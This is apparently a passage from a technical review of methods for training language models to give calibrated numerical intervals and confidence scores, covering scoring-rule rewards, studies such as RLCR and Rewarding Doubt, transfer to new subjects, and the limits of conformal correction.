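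The researchers measured the accuracy of the counts but not the coverage of the ranges. Their reward also encourages lower coverage on harder questions. If the model's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10% of the count, the range that maximises expected reward has roughly 80% coverage, but at 30% its coverage is below 50%. This does little harm when the range is only an intermediate step, but it makes the reward unsuitable for teaching honest intervals.

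### Quantiles without written bounds

Supervised training with the pinball loss doesn't need target ranges, because the loss scores a predicted quantile using only the outcome. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) used this loss to train a model to predict prices from text. They replaced the last part of the language model, which turns its activations into token probabilities, with a small layer that outputs several quantiles at once. Training minimises the average pinball loss over those quantiles. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) extends this approach by predicting 99 quantiles and giving the model eight similar examples for each question.

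This design gives every quantile a proper score, but the trained network outputs only numbers, so it can't explain its interval. A chatbot built on the original model would still write the same narrow ranges.

Park and colleagues compared an output layer trained with the pinball loss with other ways of training a model to predict numbers. The layer's predictions of how much memory a program would use had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the true values, compared with 0.93 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The layer may have been at a disadvantage because the language model stayed frozen in the one set-up of this kind that they describe in detail. The comparison measures only the accuracy of the predictions, not the coverage of the intervals.

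*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) keeps the model's own way of writing numbers and trains its digit probabilities. If a value is known only to be above 500, training raises the combined probability of all the numbers above 500. A program can then find any quantile one digit at a time, without sampling.

Suppose the model assigns 3% probability to three-digit numbers that start with 0 and 60% to those that start with 1. The 5% quantile must start with 1, because it lies 2 percentage points past the numbers that start with 0. The program finds the second digit at which those 2 points have accumulated, then finds the third digit the same way. Unlike Epstein and colleagues' token intervals, this method doesn't let a single unlikely value stretch the interval.

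### Sampling from a distribution that the prompt specifies

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to produce random numbers. A typical prompt asks for exactly one number from a named distribution with given parameters. The training set had 1,988 such prompts, covering 24 kinds of distribution, and the researchers compared two methods:

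- **Soft targets.** A program works out the correct probability of each possible next token, and training moves the model's probabilities towards those values.
- **Hard targets.** A program draws numbers from the distribution, and the model trains on them as if they were ordinary correct answers. Each draw carries less information, so this took about ten times as many training steps.

The researchers then drew 1,000 answers per prompt and measured the distance between the answers and the requested distribution. Both methods reduced this distance by a median factor of two to four, including on kinds of distribution that weren't in the training set. Some models got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic. *Sample What You Say* (2026) pursues the same goal with reinforcement learning.

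Sampling from a stated distribution is a different skill from judging how uncertain to be. A prompt that asks for a number from a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 contains everything the model needs, and the training program can compute the right answer without real-world data. A question about the silver deficit doesn't include a standard deviation, so the model has to work out the right spread from how reliable its own information is. A model that wrongly assigned almost all its probability to a deficit between 110 and 120 million ounces would give intervals that were too narrow, even if it sampled from that distribution perfectly.

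Baldelli and colleagues make the same distinction, using calibration to mean matching a target distribution, not epistemic uncertainty. Their work is still relevant because post-trained models tend to repeat their best guess, which hides any uncertainty. Training them to sample might fix this. One could test this by asking a model for the silver deficit and a few hundred similar quantities, 100 times each, before and after the training, and comparing how often the central 90% of its answers contains the true value.

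The hard-target method also shows what ordinary fine-tuning on real outcomes could achieve. Each outcome is like one draw from the distribution that a well-informed forecaster would give, and fine-tuning uses the log score, which is proper, so the model should learn the right spread. But Baldelli and colleagues could make 16 fresh draws for each prompt on every pass through the data, whereas a real question, such as the size of the 2025 silver deficit, has only one outcome. A model that trains on that figure repeatedly can memorise it. To learn a spread, the model has to learn from how outcomes vary across similar questions.

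### Rewarding the spread of repeated answers

Park and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on intervals. They trained Qwen3-4B to predict quantities from text, using the leave-one-out CRPS reward, which credits each of 12 answers for what it adds to the whole set. In two of the tasks, the model reads a computer program and predicts how long it will run on a graphics chip or how much memory it will use. In the other three, it reads a molecule written as a string of letters and symbols and predicts how well it dissolves in water, the energy released when it does (hydration energy), or how readily it mixes with fats rather than water (lipophilicity).

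The model gives one number per answer and no interval. At test time, the researchers drew 32 answers to each question, averaged them to get a prediction, and used their spread to measure uncertainty. They compared the new reward with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that rewards each answer for a small squared error.

The main result is the coverage error, the gap between the nominal 90% and the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals, averaged over the five tasks. It was 3 percentage points with the CRPS reward, 15 with supervised fine-tuning and 42 with the squared-error reward. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 points, so the two larger errors must come mainly from intervals that were too narrow.

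Accuracy improved as well. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of programs rose from 0.61 to 0.66 for running time and from 0.93 to 0.96 for memory. The error for hydration energy fell from 2.76 to 2.36 kilocalories per mole. Training with the squared-error reward plus a bonus for varied answers was less accurate than training with the CRPS reward on every task.

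### How much the rescaling contributed

Before measuring coverage, Park and colleagues multiplied each method's predicted spreads by a single factor fitted to known outcomes. This correction, of the same general kind as a conformal one, can fix intervals that are all too narrow by the same proportion, so the coverage errors don't show whether the trained model's own spread was the right size.

Other figures in the paper suggest that it was much too small. For each molecule task, the researchers report the average error of the predictions and the standard deviation of the unscaled answers. If errors follow a bell curve and every question has the reported spread, these two figures imply the following coverage for 90% intervals before rescaling.

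| Quantity | Supervised fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | CRPS reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in water | 25% | 23% | 37% |
| Hydration energy | 15% | 9% | 17% |
| Lipophilicity | 34% | 9% | 21% |

These are rough estimates, but a separate measurement supports them. During training on running times, the researchers recorded how often the true value fell between the lowest and highest of the 12 answers. If the answers had the right spread, this would happen 11 times in 13, or 85% of the time, by the same reasoning as with the remembered cities. The CRPS reward raised the share from 37.7% to 53.6%, still far below 85%.

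Two features of the training could have kept the spread small. With only 12 answers, the reward favours a spread about 15% below the right one. The training also used GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which made models severely overconfident in Bereket and Leskovec's experiment.

Repetition may matter more. The full 300-step training run would show the model each of the 6,000 code examples about 13 times. A molecule's solubility is fixed, so once the model has learned it, the CRPS is best when all 12 answers are identical. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their reward as a better learning signal, not a way to keep the model uncertain at the end of training. But the uncertainty that matters is about molecules the model hasn't seen, and the test molecules have different core structures from those in training.

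The rescaling applied the same correction to all three methods, so the remaining difference between 0.03 and 0.15 can't come from intervals that were uniformly too narrow. The spread under the CRPS reward must have had a better shape or varied more appropriately from question to question. The researchers also found that this spread followed the size of the errors more closely than it did under the other two methods.

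The squared-error reward did very poorly for a simpler reason. On the memory task, the model trained with it typically gave answers that differed by a tiny fraction of a byte, while its predictions were off by almost 30,000 bytes on average. Where all the answers are the same, their spread is zero, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it at zero.

The new reward gave the best CRPS, which also reflects sharpness, on four of the five tasks, although the margins over supervised fine-tuning were sometimes small (0.498 against 0.505 for lipophilicity). Some of the gain comes from better central estimates. For solubility, though, the average error barely changed while the CRPS fell by 9%, so the spread probably improved.

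The exception was running time, where the new reward had a worse CRPS (0.339) than supervised fine-tuning (0.307). The model trained with the new reward was more accurate, but the spread of its answers was only about a third as large, and it did badly on a few difficult programs. Park and colleagues point out that it scores slightly better than supervised fine-tuning if the worst 2% of cases are excluded. An honest forecaster would have given much wider intervals for those cases, so excluding them removes much of what the score is supposed to measure.

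This is the best available evidence that training on numerical outcomes can make a language model's uncertainty more informative. But to get intervals with about 90% coverage, a user would have to sample the model many times and then apply a correction fitted to known outcomes. The study didn't apply the same correction to the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the final coverage depended on training.

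### Learning to predict one's own error

In *From Critic to Confidence*, Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) obtained a measure of uncertainty from the critic, a second network that developers normally throw away. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the critic alongside the model to predict how much reward the model's answer will get. If the reward depends on the size of the error, predicting the reward amounts to predicting the error.

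Their method, CARE-PPO, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to estimate the carbohydrates in a described meal and the price of a household appliance. The model reasons in words and gives a single number. In one version, the reward is minus the absolute error. In the other, the reward follows a bell curve, so an estimate that is 7.5 grams off gets about 75% of the maximum and one that is 30 grams off gets almost nothing. After training, the researchers kept the critic and used its prediction as a confidence score.

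To test the scores, they removed the least confident predictions step by step and measured how fast the average error of the rest fell. They compared this with the ideal case, in which the predictions with the largest errors are removed first. The critic's scores came closer to this ideal than token probabilities or the models' stated confidence. Both versions also made smaller errors than the untrained model and a model rewarded only for landing within a fixed distance of the truth. Supervised fine-tuning gave the most accurate estimates, but none of the confidence measures worked well with it.

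The critic has an advantage over a model that states its own confidence, because it trains on the squared difference between its prediction and the actual reward, which makes the true average reward its best prediction, and because its confidence score doesn't affect the reward of the model that writes the estimates. Training therefore doesn't reward that model for bad answers that are easy to be sure about.

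CARE-PPO doesn't produce intervals, and its test measures only whether confidence ranks predictions correctly. A critic that understated every error by half would do equally well. But the critic's predictions of reward could be converted into intervals. With the bell-curve reward, if errors have a standard deviation of 10 grams, the average reward is 71% of the maximum, and with 20 grams it is 45%. A predicted reward of 71% could therefore be converted into a 90% interval of 16 grams either side of the estimate, and one of 45% into 33 grams. The researchers already have the data needed to measure the coverage of such intervals.

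### Stated probabilities over ranges

A model can also write a whole distribution, which avoids repeated sampling. In *GPU Forecasters*, GPT-OSS-20B predicts how much faster a new version of a program will run than a reference version. It gives a probability for each of eight ordered ranges, from much slower to much faster, and names the most likely one. The researchers compared three rewards. The first gave a point for naming the right range, the second added a term based on the Brier score, and the third instead added a term based on the CRPS. They tested the models on 480 programs for the six computing tasks used in training.

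| Reward | ECE | Error of the predicted speedup | Best speedup found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.441 | 0.64 | 82.9% |
| Right range | 0.410 | 0.76 | 81.6% |
| Right range and CRPS | 0.416 | 0.74 | 81.8% |
| Right range and Brier | 0.335 | 0.77 | 84.9% |

The last column gives the best speedup among the programs that the model ranked highest, as a share of the best speedup available. The differences in this column are smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the untrained model, so they may be due to chance. The Brier term clearly reduced the calibration error, but an error of 0.335 is still very large. The predicted speedups became less accurate under every reward.

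Adding the Brier term also made stated confidence a better predictor of the size of the error, while rewarding only the right range made it a worse one. But calibration was measured only for the range that the model thought most likely. The researchers did not measure the coverage of intervals, which they could have done by joining neighbouring ranges until they held 90% of the stated probability.

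They were surprised that the CRPS did worse than the Brier score, since the CRPS takes account of the order of the ranges. The difference in scale between the two terms may be the reason. If a model puts all its probability on the range next to the right one, the Brier term penalizes it by a full point, but the CRPS term by only a seventh of a point. Most mistakes on this task probably fall close to the truth, so the CRPS term would have penalized overconfidence only lightly. Giving the CRPS term a larger weight would be an easy way to test this explanation.

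### Five proper scores on the same questions

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of proper score matters when everything else stays the same. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about the news and evaluated it on 965 others. The model read articles published before a cutoff date and stated the probability that an event would happen. This set-up follows *Future-as-Label* (2026), which rewarded a smaller model with the log score. Turtel and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation to preserve each score's incentives.

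Two of the five scores belong to a family that can give some probabilities more weight than others. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%. The table gives the results on the held-out questions, where a discrimination of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
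| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Training improved the forecasts under every score, but part of the improvement was probably a general shift toward lower probabilities. Only 28.5% of the events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one. A program could make a similar adjustment by lowering all the probabilities, but this would not improve discrimination because their order would stay the same. The fairly small rise in discrimination, from 0.725 to 0.751, is therefore better evidence that training taught the model something about individual questions. The researchers did not compare the trained models with a recalibrated version of the original.

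Beta(8,8) is also a proper scoring rule, but training with it left the calibration error almost unchanged. It weights a small error near 50% over a thousand times as heavily as the same error near 10%, and most of these events were unlikely, so the model had almost no incentive to get low probabilities right. The interval score has a milder version of this problem, because its incentive is weak near its optimum. The other four scores gave similar results, and the main comparison used only one training run per score.

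Some of the questions concern quantities, such as whether US consumer prices will have risen by at least 4.0% over the year to March 2026. Asking the same model about 2%, 3% and 5% as well would produce a distribution for inflation, from which a program could calculate an interval. Training on yes-or-no questions might therefore improve intervals indirectly, although a model that answers each question separately could give inconsistent probabilities, such as a higher one for at least 5% than for at least 4%.

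### Written intervals or sampled ones as the target

Researchers can train the spread of a model's answers to serve as the interval, so the model never has to translate its uncertainty into bounds. Each answer is a single number, a format that models already handle well. *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens* (2026) similarly uses a CRPS reward to train a weather model, whose CRPS fell by about 2% to 6% at lead times from one to fifteen days.

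Even with a perfectly calibrated spread, however, a user must sample 19 answers for the range from lowest to highest to reach 90% coverage, and 199 to reach 99%. The spread also changes with the temperature setting, which is unrelated to how much information the model has. Someone who asks only once sees a single number with no indication of its uncertainty. In a test on solubility, Park and colleagues found that having the model reason before answering made its answers both less accurate and less varied, so sampling may work poorly with the reasoning models that people now use for difficult forecasts.

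A model can write an interval in a single response and use it in later reasoning, for example when deciding whether to accept a contract. A reader can also check a written interval directly against the outcome, whereas an interval has to be computed from a set of sampled answers. Training is simple in principle because the interval score gives each response its own reward, without a leave-one-out calculation. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn to write several possible answers in one response, with a confidence for each, though for medical diagnoses and similar questions, not for quantities.

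A model can improve its written intervals just by making them all wider, without learning where its errors are large. This shortcut is harder with sampled answers, because the model has to spread its guesses over particular values. But sampling has problems too, as the small unscaled spread in Park and colleagues' experiment shows. The two training targets need a direct comparison that uses the same questions, the same number of training steps and a correction fitted to the same outcomes.

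The table lists the training studies, with their results on tasks similar to those in training.

| Study | What the model outputs | What training favours | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Written range for remaining cost | Narrow ranges that contain the cost, with other terms | Untrained model | Coverage rose from 10.5% to 47%, with no nominal level |
| Liu and colleagues | Written range, then a count | Bounds close to the true count, and accurate counts | Same training without the range reward | Accuracy slightly better; no coverage figures |
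| Baldelli and colleagues | One random number | Matching the distribution in the prompt | Untrained models | Sampling error fell by a factor of two to four; no real quantities |
| Park and colleagues | One number per answer; the interval comes from 32 answers | Each answer's contribution to the CRPS | Supervised fine-tuning; squared-error reward | Coverage error of 0.03, against 0.15 and 0.42, all after rescaling; CRPS better on four of five tasks; accuracy better |
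| Dhaliwal and colleagues | One number; the critic supplies the confidence | Small errors | Untrained model; supervised fine-tuning; right-or-wrong reward | Confidence followed errors better; accuracy better than the untrained model's but worse than with fine-tuning; no intervals |
| *GPU Forecasters* | Probabilities for eight ordered ranges | The right range, with or without a Brier or CRPS term | Untrained model | ECE fell from 0.441 to 0.335 with the Brier term; accuracy worse; no coverage figures |
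| Turtel and colleagues | Probability of an event | One of five proper scores | Untrained model | ECE fell from 0.110 to 0.043 with the log score; discrimination slightly better; no intervals |

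## Whether the gains carry over to new domains

Questions can be new to a model trained on commodity deficits in four ways. If the model trained on silver, platinum and wheat, a question about copper would be new but of a familiar kind. Hospital waiting times would be a new subject. Giving the probability that the silver deficit exceeds 160 million ounces, instead of an interval, would be a new answer format. Next year's silver deficit would be an event after training, which no training set could have included.

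Most tests of training on numerical outcomes used new questions similar to those in the training data. *GPU Forecasters*, for example, uses the same form for its training examples and test questions. Good results on such a test may come from a correction that works only for that subject.

### What a uniform correction does elsewhere

If a model's errors follow a bell curve and its 90% intervals contain the truth 60% of the time, the intervals extend 0.842 standard deviations of the error on either side of the estimate instead of the 1.645 needed. Multiplying every width by 1.645/0.842, or 1.95, would raise coverage to 90%, and training with the interval score could teach the model to do this.

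The table shows how the model scores if it then widens its intervals by the same factor on two new subjects. Before training, its intervals were almost the right width on one subject and far too narrow on the other. The scores assume a standard deviation of 10, for which an honest interval scores 41 on average (lower is better).

| Subject | Coverage, before and after | Factor needed | Score, before and after |
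|---|---|---|---|
| Training subject | 60%, 90% | 1.95 | 61, 41 |
| New subject, intervals almost right | 85%, 99.5% | 1.14 | 42, 57 |
| New subject, intervals far too narrow | 30%, 55% | 4.27 | 102, 67 |

The training made the intervals worse on one new subject and left them much too narrow on the other. If the test questions were split evenly between the two subjects, average coverage would still rise from 58% to 77% and the average score would improve from 72 to 62, so the training would seem to have carried over.

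A proper test therefore checks each new subject separately to see whether the intervals are as wide as its difficulty requires. In this example, training should widen the intervals by about 14% on one new subject and more than fourfold on the other. If it widens them by a factor of about 1.95 on both, the model has only learned to multiply its widths by a constant. A researcher can run the same check within a subject by grouping the questions by how much training changed the width, then seeing whether coverage is close to 90% in every group.

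On the new subject, the trained model's intervals should be wider where its errors are larger, and they should also get a better interval score than the untrained model's intervals multiplied by 1.95. The first result isn't enough by itself, because the untrained model's widths may already follow its errors to some extent, and multiplying them all by a constant preserves that.

*Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) studies language models that guide a search for equations to fit data. It reports several of these measurements: coverage, the interval score, and the ratio of interval widths inside and outside the original domain. For intervals that a model writes itself, Qin and Andriushchenko's benchmark would be a good starting point, because its logarithmic score makes widths comparable across subjects. A researcher could train on some of its subjects and test on the rest. No published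 study appears to have done this, so the best evidence on transfer comes from models that state their confidence in an answer.

### RLCR on six unfamiliar tests

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 (7B) with RLCR, which rewards a correct answer and subtracts a Brier penalty for the stated confidence. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers kept both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often had to guess. The model wrote an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with it, then a confidence.

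The experiment compared RLCR with the untrained model and with a second model rewarded only for correct answers. A separate classifier of the same size was also trained to predict whether that second model's answers were right. Each HotpotQA test question came with both paragraphs needed to answer it. The last two columns show averages over six tests not used in training.

| Method | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar tests | Discrimination, unfamiliar tests |
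|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR roughly halved the calibration error on the unfamiliar tests, but the remaining error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA. The results for individual tests suggest why. The last column shows what the error would be if every answer from the RLCR model were given a confidence of 62%, the model's accuracy on HotpotQA.

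| Test | Accuracy with RLCR | ECE, untrained | ECE, RLCR | ECE, always 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

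RLCR helped most where the model was often wrong and did harm on CommonsenseQA, where the model was nearly always right. The trained model was best calibrated on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was almost the same as on HotpotQA. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that the people they trained were also well calibrated mainly on tests of a particular difficulty.

The two extreme tests resemble the two new subjects in the widening example. On CommonsenseQA, the model got only 9% of answers wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 9 of the 30 points of calibration error, and the rest must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA, it got only 12% right, so at least 22 of the 34 points must be overconfidence. If all the error was underconfidence on CommonsenseQA and overconfidence on SimpleQA, average confidence was about 61% on the first and 46% on the second, a difference of 15 points, while accuracy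 differed by 79. The true difference in confidence may be somewhat larger, because some of the error on these tests probably ran the other way.

Stating 62% confidence for every answer would give an average calibration error of 0.24 across the six tests, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. Most of the improvement in calibration could therefore come from a general drop in confidence. But a uniform drop can't improve discrimination, and RLCR's discrimination was higher than the untrained model's on all six tests. On TriviaQA, for instance, it was 0.73 compared with 0.51. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, was 0.41 for the untrained model and 0.21 for RLCR, and it would be 0.25 for always stating 62%. So the model seems to have learned something about which answers are likely to be wrong that applies to other subjects, but it learned much less about how confident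 to be on a new subject as a whole.

The pattern held for other models and training data. On the same six tests, RLCR reduced the average error from 0.48 to 0.20 for OLMo 2 (7B) and from 0.28 to 0.17 for Qwen3 (8B). Training Qwen2.5 on 15,000 mathematics problems instead of HotpotQA reduced its error on five non-mathematical tests from 0.45 to 0.25. The error on CommonsenseQA again rose from zero, this time to 0.34.

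Damani and colleagues also tested whether the written analysis was responsible for the gains. Without it, RLCR's average error on unfamiliar tests rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded only for correctness lowered its error from 0.46 to 0.39, so the reward mattered more than the analysis.

Training on one answer format can also cause errors in another. One version of the mathematics model, which had some supervised fine-tuning before RLCR, scored 43.8% accuracy on the non-mathematical tests, below the untrained model's 47.8%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%. A model trained only to write intervals might similarly misuse the format on other questions, and a low score would then be weak evidence about its uncertainty.

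### Rewarding Doubt, and a change of format

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, trained Llama 3 (8B) on TriviaQA with a version of the log score. The model answered each question, then stated its confidence from 0 to 10. Training rewarded only the stated confidence, which removes any incentive to answer badly on purpose. The researchers tested the model on CommonsenseQA and on MedQA, which contains medical exam questions. Both are multiple-choice, so the answer format changed as well as the subject.

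The table again includes a constant confidence, here the model's 63% accuracy on TriviaQA.

| Test | Accuracy after training | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | ECE, always 63% | Discrimination, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.59, 0.86 |
| MedQA | 52% | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.51, 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72% | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.085 | 0.54, 0.64 |

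Calibration error fell a lot on MedQA, but always stating 63% would have done equally well. On CommonsenseQA, the constant would have done much better than the trained model. As with RLCR, the evidence for transfer is in the discrimination, which rose on both new tests, though by only about a third to a little over half as much as on TriviaQA.

A small classifier that used the model's activations was just as well calibrated on TriviaQA, with an error of 0.019, but its discrimination was only 0.55 on MedQA and 0.54 on CommonsenseQA. The performance of Damani and colleagues' separate classifier also fell more on unfamiliar tests than that of the model that stated its own confidence. They suggest this may be because the model can draw on the internal representations it used to find the answer, and because its confidence has to keep adapting during training as its answers improve. Both explanations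 are plausible, but neither study tested them separately.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested a larger change of format, in which the model answered QAMPARI questions that have several correct answers and gave a confidence for each answer. The untrained model had a calibration error of 0.532. Training the model to rate one answer per question reduced the error to 0.178, compared with 0.106 for training on the several-answer format, so most of the benefit carried over.

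### Why intervals may be harder

Interval widths are harder to carry over to a new subject than confidence levels, because a confidence of 60% means the same thing in every subject and widths have no common scale. A model that knows little about a new subject can state its usual accuracy as its confidence and, as the constants show, often do tolerably well. It can't apply a width of 40 million ounces either side from silver to inflation. It could reuse a relative width, such as 20% either side, but the right one may be 1% for a country's population next year and 300% for a start-up's revenue.

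In one of Damani and colleagues' examples, the question is about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, which none of the eight paragraphs states. The trained model answers "French", notes that the text has no direct information, and gives a confidence of 40%. Missing evidence is a reason for doubt in any subject, which may be why discrimination carries over. If no article gave the silver deficit, that would also be a reason to widen the interval, but setting the width would require information about how much silver deficits usually vary.

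A model trained to report its confidence assesses an answer it has already written, while a model that writes an interval must estimate the likely error as it chooses the bounds. Piskorz and colleagues' probe, which predicts how widely a model's answers will vary, became much less reliable when it was moved from artificial series to real ones.

Numerical feedback might partly offset these problems because it also shows how far an interval missed, whereas a right-or-wrong result gives a model very little information. A model trained on thousands of these distances across many subjects might learn how much different kinds of quantity usually vary. Neither RLCR nor Rewarding Doubt used training data from many subjects.

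### Numbers outside the training range

Park and colleagues tested extrapolation with an artificial task in which a small model, Qwen2.5 (0.5B), sees a number x and predicts a number y. They drew each y from a mixture of two bell curves whose positions and spread depend on x. The 1,200 training examples have x between −6 and 6, but the test also includes values outside that range. For x between 6 and 10, the model trained with the CRPS reward followed the true curve better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning or the squared-error reward. It also gave the best ranking among the language-model methods, though a specialised ensemble of neural networks had a smaller error.

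The researchers plotted the spread of the answers but reported only the error and the rank correlation, so the results don't show whether the intervals widened enough outside the training range. The task is well suited to testing this. Under the formula for y, its standard deviation is never more than about 0.8 and is only 0.13 at x = 8, while the trained model's typical error over the whole test was 1.49. Most of the error must therefore come from not knowing the curve, and an honest interval at x = 8 would have to be far wider than the random variation in y.

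The molecule tasks test a milder kind of transfer, to molecules with unfamiliar core structures, but Park and colleagues don't report coverage for them separately. They also list differences between training and test data among the problems their method doesn't eliminate.

Baldelli and colleagues provide clearer evidence of transfer, but for a different skill, drawing random numbers from a distribution specified in the prompt. They tested the trained models on 12 kinds of distribution that weren't in the training set. Some closely resembled the training distributions, such as a bell curve cut off at both ends. One was a mixture of four bell curves, with more peaks than any distribution in training. Training improved results on these new kinds too, and even the worst of four rewordings of the prompt gave better results after training than the best one did before.

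The training also had some effect on ordinary language. When the researchers asked Qwen3 (14B) 100 times for a random city, animal or similar item, the average number of different answers rose from 11 to 49 with soft targets. But the average fell in the two Llama models.

These results suggest that a model can learn a way of expressing spread that works beyond the training examples, but they don't show that it can find the right spread for a quantity it is unsure about. A model trained to vary its answers may also vary them when it should be certain. Baldelli and colleagues' tests of general ability couldn't detect this because they used only the model's most likely output. One could check by asking the same model many times for both well-known facts and uncertain quantities. Only its answers about the uncertain quantities should vary.

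### Events after training

A forecasting model may seem to handle new events when it has had access to the answers. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this can happen: the model may be given material from after the forecast date, or its training data may contain the outcome. They list calibration under changing conditions and live tests that avoid such leaks among the main tasks for future research.

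Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post from March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. The reward was the Brier score. Mantic tested the model on questions from a forecasting tournament held in the second quarter of 2025. On the tournament's scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

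The model's average score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Because the score is logarithmic, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 65% to 69%. Always predicting 18.8%, the share of such events that happened in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. The gain was only about 3 points when the model worked without Mantic's research summaries and forecasting tools.

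The test questions were new to the model, but its training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so some were written months after the test events. A question from September 2025 about whether a ceasefire would last reveals that there was a ceasefire, which might help the model answer a question from May about whether one would be agreed. The model's original knowledge ended before August 2024, but fine-tuning could have added such hints. To rule this out, Mantic would have to train only on questions resolved before the tournament began.

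Although Mantic's questions have yes-or-no answers, its method resembles interval forecasting. The model describes several scenarios for when an event will next occur, giving each a weight and a distribution of dates. A program combines them to calculate the probability that the event happens before the deadline, and it could just as easily calculate a 90% interval for the date. But the reward depends on the distribution at only one point per question, the deadline, and Mantic didn't report how often such intervals would contain the true date. It had begun to train models on numerical questions, such as economic indicators, but gave no results.

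An independent developer's experiment included numerical questions about future events. The developer used reinforcement learning to fine-tune OpenAI's o4-mini on 344 forecasting questions, then entered it in a live tournament in September and October 2025. The table compares the fine-tuned model's average scores with those of a simpler bot that used the ordinary o4-mini.

| Questions | Fine-tuned bot | Ordinary o4-mini bot |
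|---|---|---|
| 9 numerical | 14.59 | 9.25 |
| 26 yes-or-no | −0.70 | 2.40 |
| All 35 | 3.23 | 4.16 |

Nine questions are far too few to show that fine-tuning helps with numeric forecasts. Of the three bots, the fine-tuned one had the best score on five questions. If all three were equally good, each would have the best score on at least five about 14% of the time. The fine-tuned bot also used a more elaborate system, with three teams of agents researching each question, which could have raised or lowered its scores regardless of fine-tuning.

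A coverage test with nine questions would be equally uninformative. A model whose 90% intervals contain the correct answer only 75% of the time would still have a 30% chance of containing it on at least eight of the nine. With 100 independent questions, such a model would usually score between 67% and 83%, below the usual range for a calibrated model.

### Where a conformal correction stops working

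A conformal correction guarantees coverage only if new questions come from the same mix as the past ones. If the model makes larger mistakes on a new subject, its misses are more likely to exceed the margin computed from past misses, and coverage falls below the target.

In the widening example, a conformal correction that scales the widths, based on a long record from the training subject, would also multiply them by 1.95, so it would give the same 99.5% and 55% coverage on the two new subjects. A correction that adds a fixed margin can fail even more obviously. In the earlier example, the margin calculated from nine commodity forecasts was 25 million ounces. Extending an inflation forecast of 2% to 4% by 25 percentage points on each side would produce a range from −23% to 29%.

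More sophisticated methods rely on similar assumptions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proves that, as the number of past cases grows, its intervals approach the right coverage for almost every individual input, which is a much stronger guarantee than correct coverage on average. The theorem assumes that the past and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the model's predicted quantiles approach the true ones. The second assumption may fail on an unfamiliar subject.

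Coverage falls less if only some of the questions change. If a fifth of the new questions come from the subject with 55% coverage and the rest from the training subject, overall coverage would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 55%, or 83%. If the new questions only mix the kinds already in the record in different proportions, a program can restore coverage by giving more weight to the past questions that resemble them, but it can't do this for a subject unlike any in the record.

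Outcomes from the new subject can be used to correct the intervals directly, and nine are enough for a rough margin at the 90% level. A weather forecaster can collect nine outcomes in nine days, but an annual figure like the silver deficit takes nine years, unless past years can be used instead. Training that carries over would be most useful for quantities whose outcomes arrive slowly or never, because no correction can be fitted in time. But the lack of outcomes also makes it hard to check whether the training has carried over.
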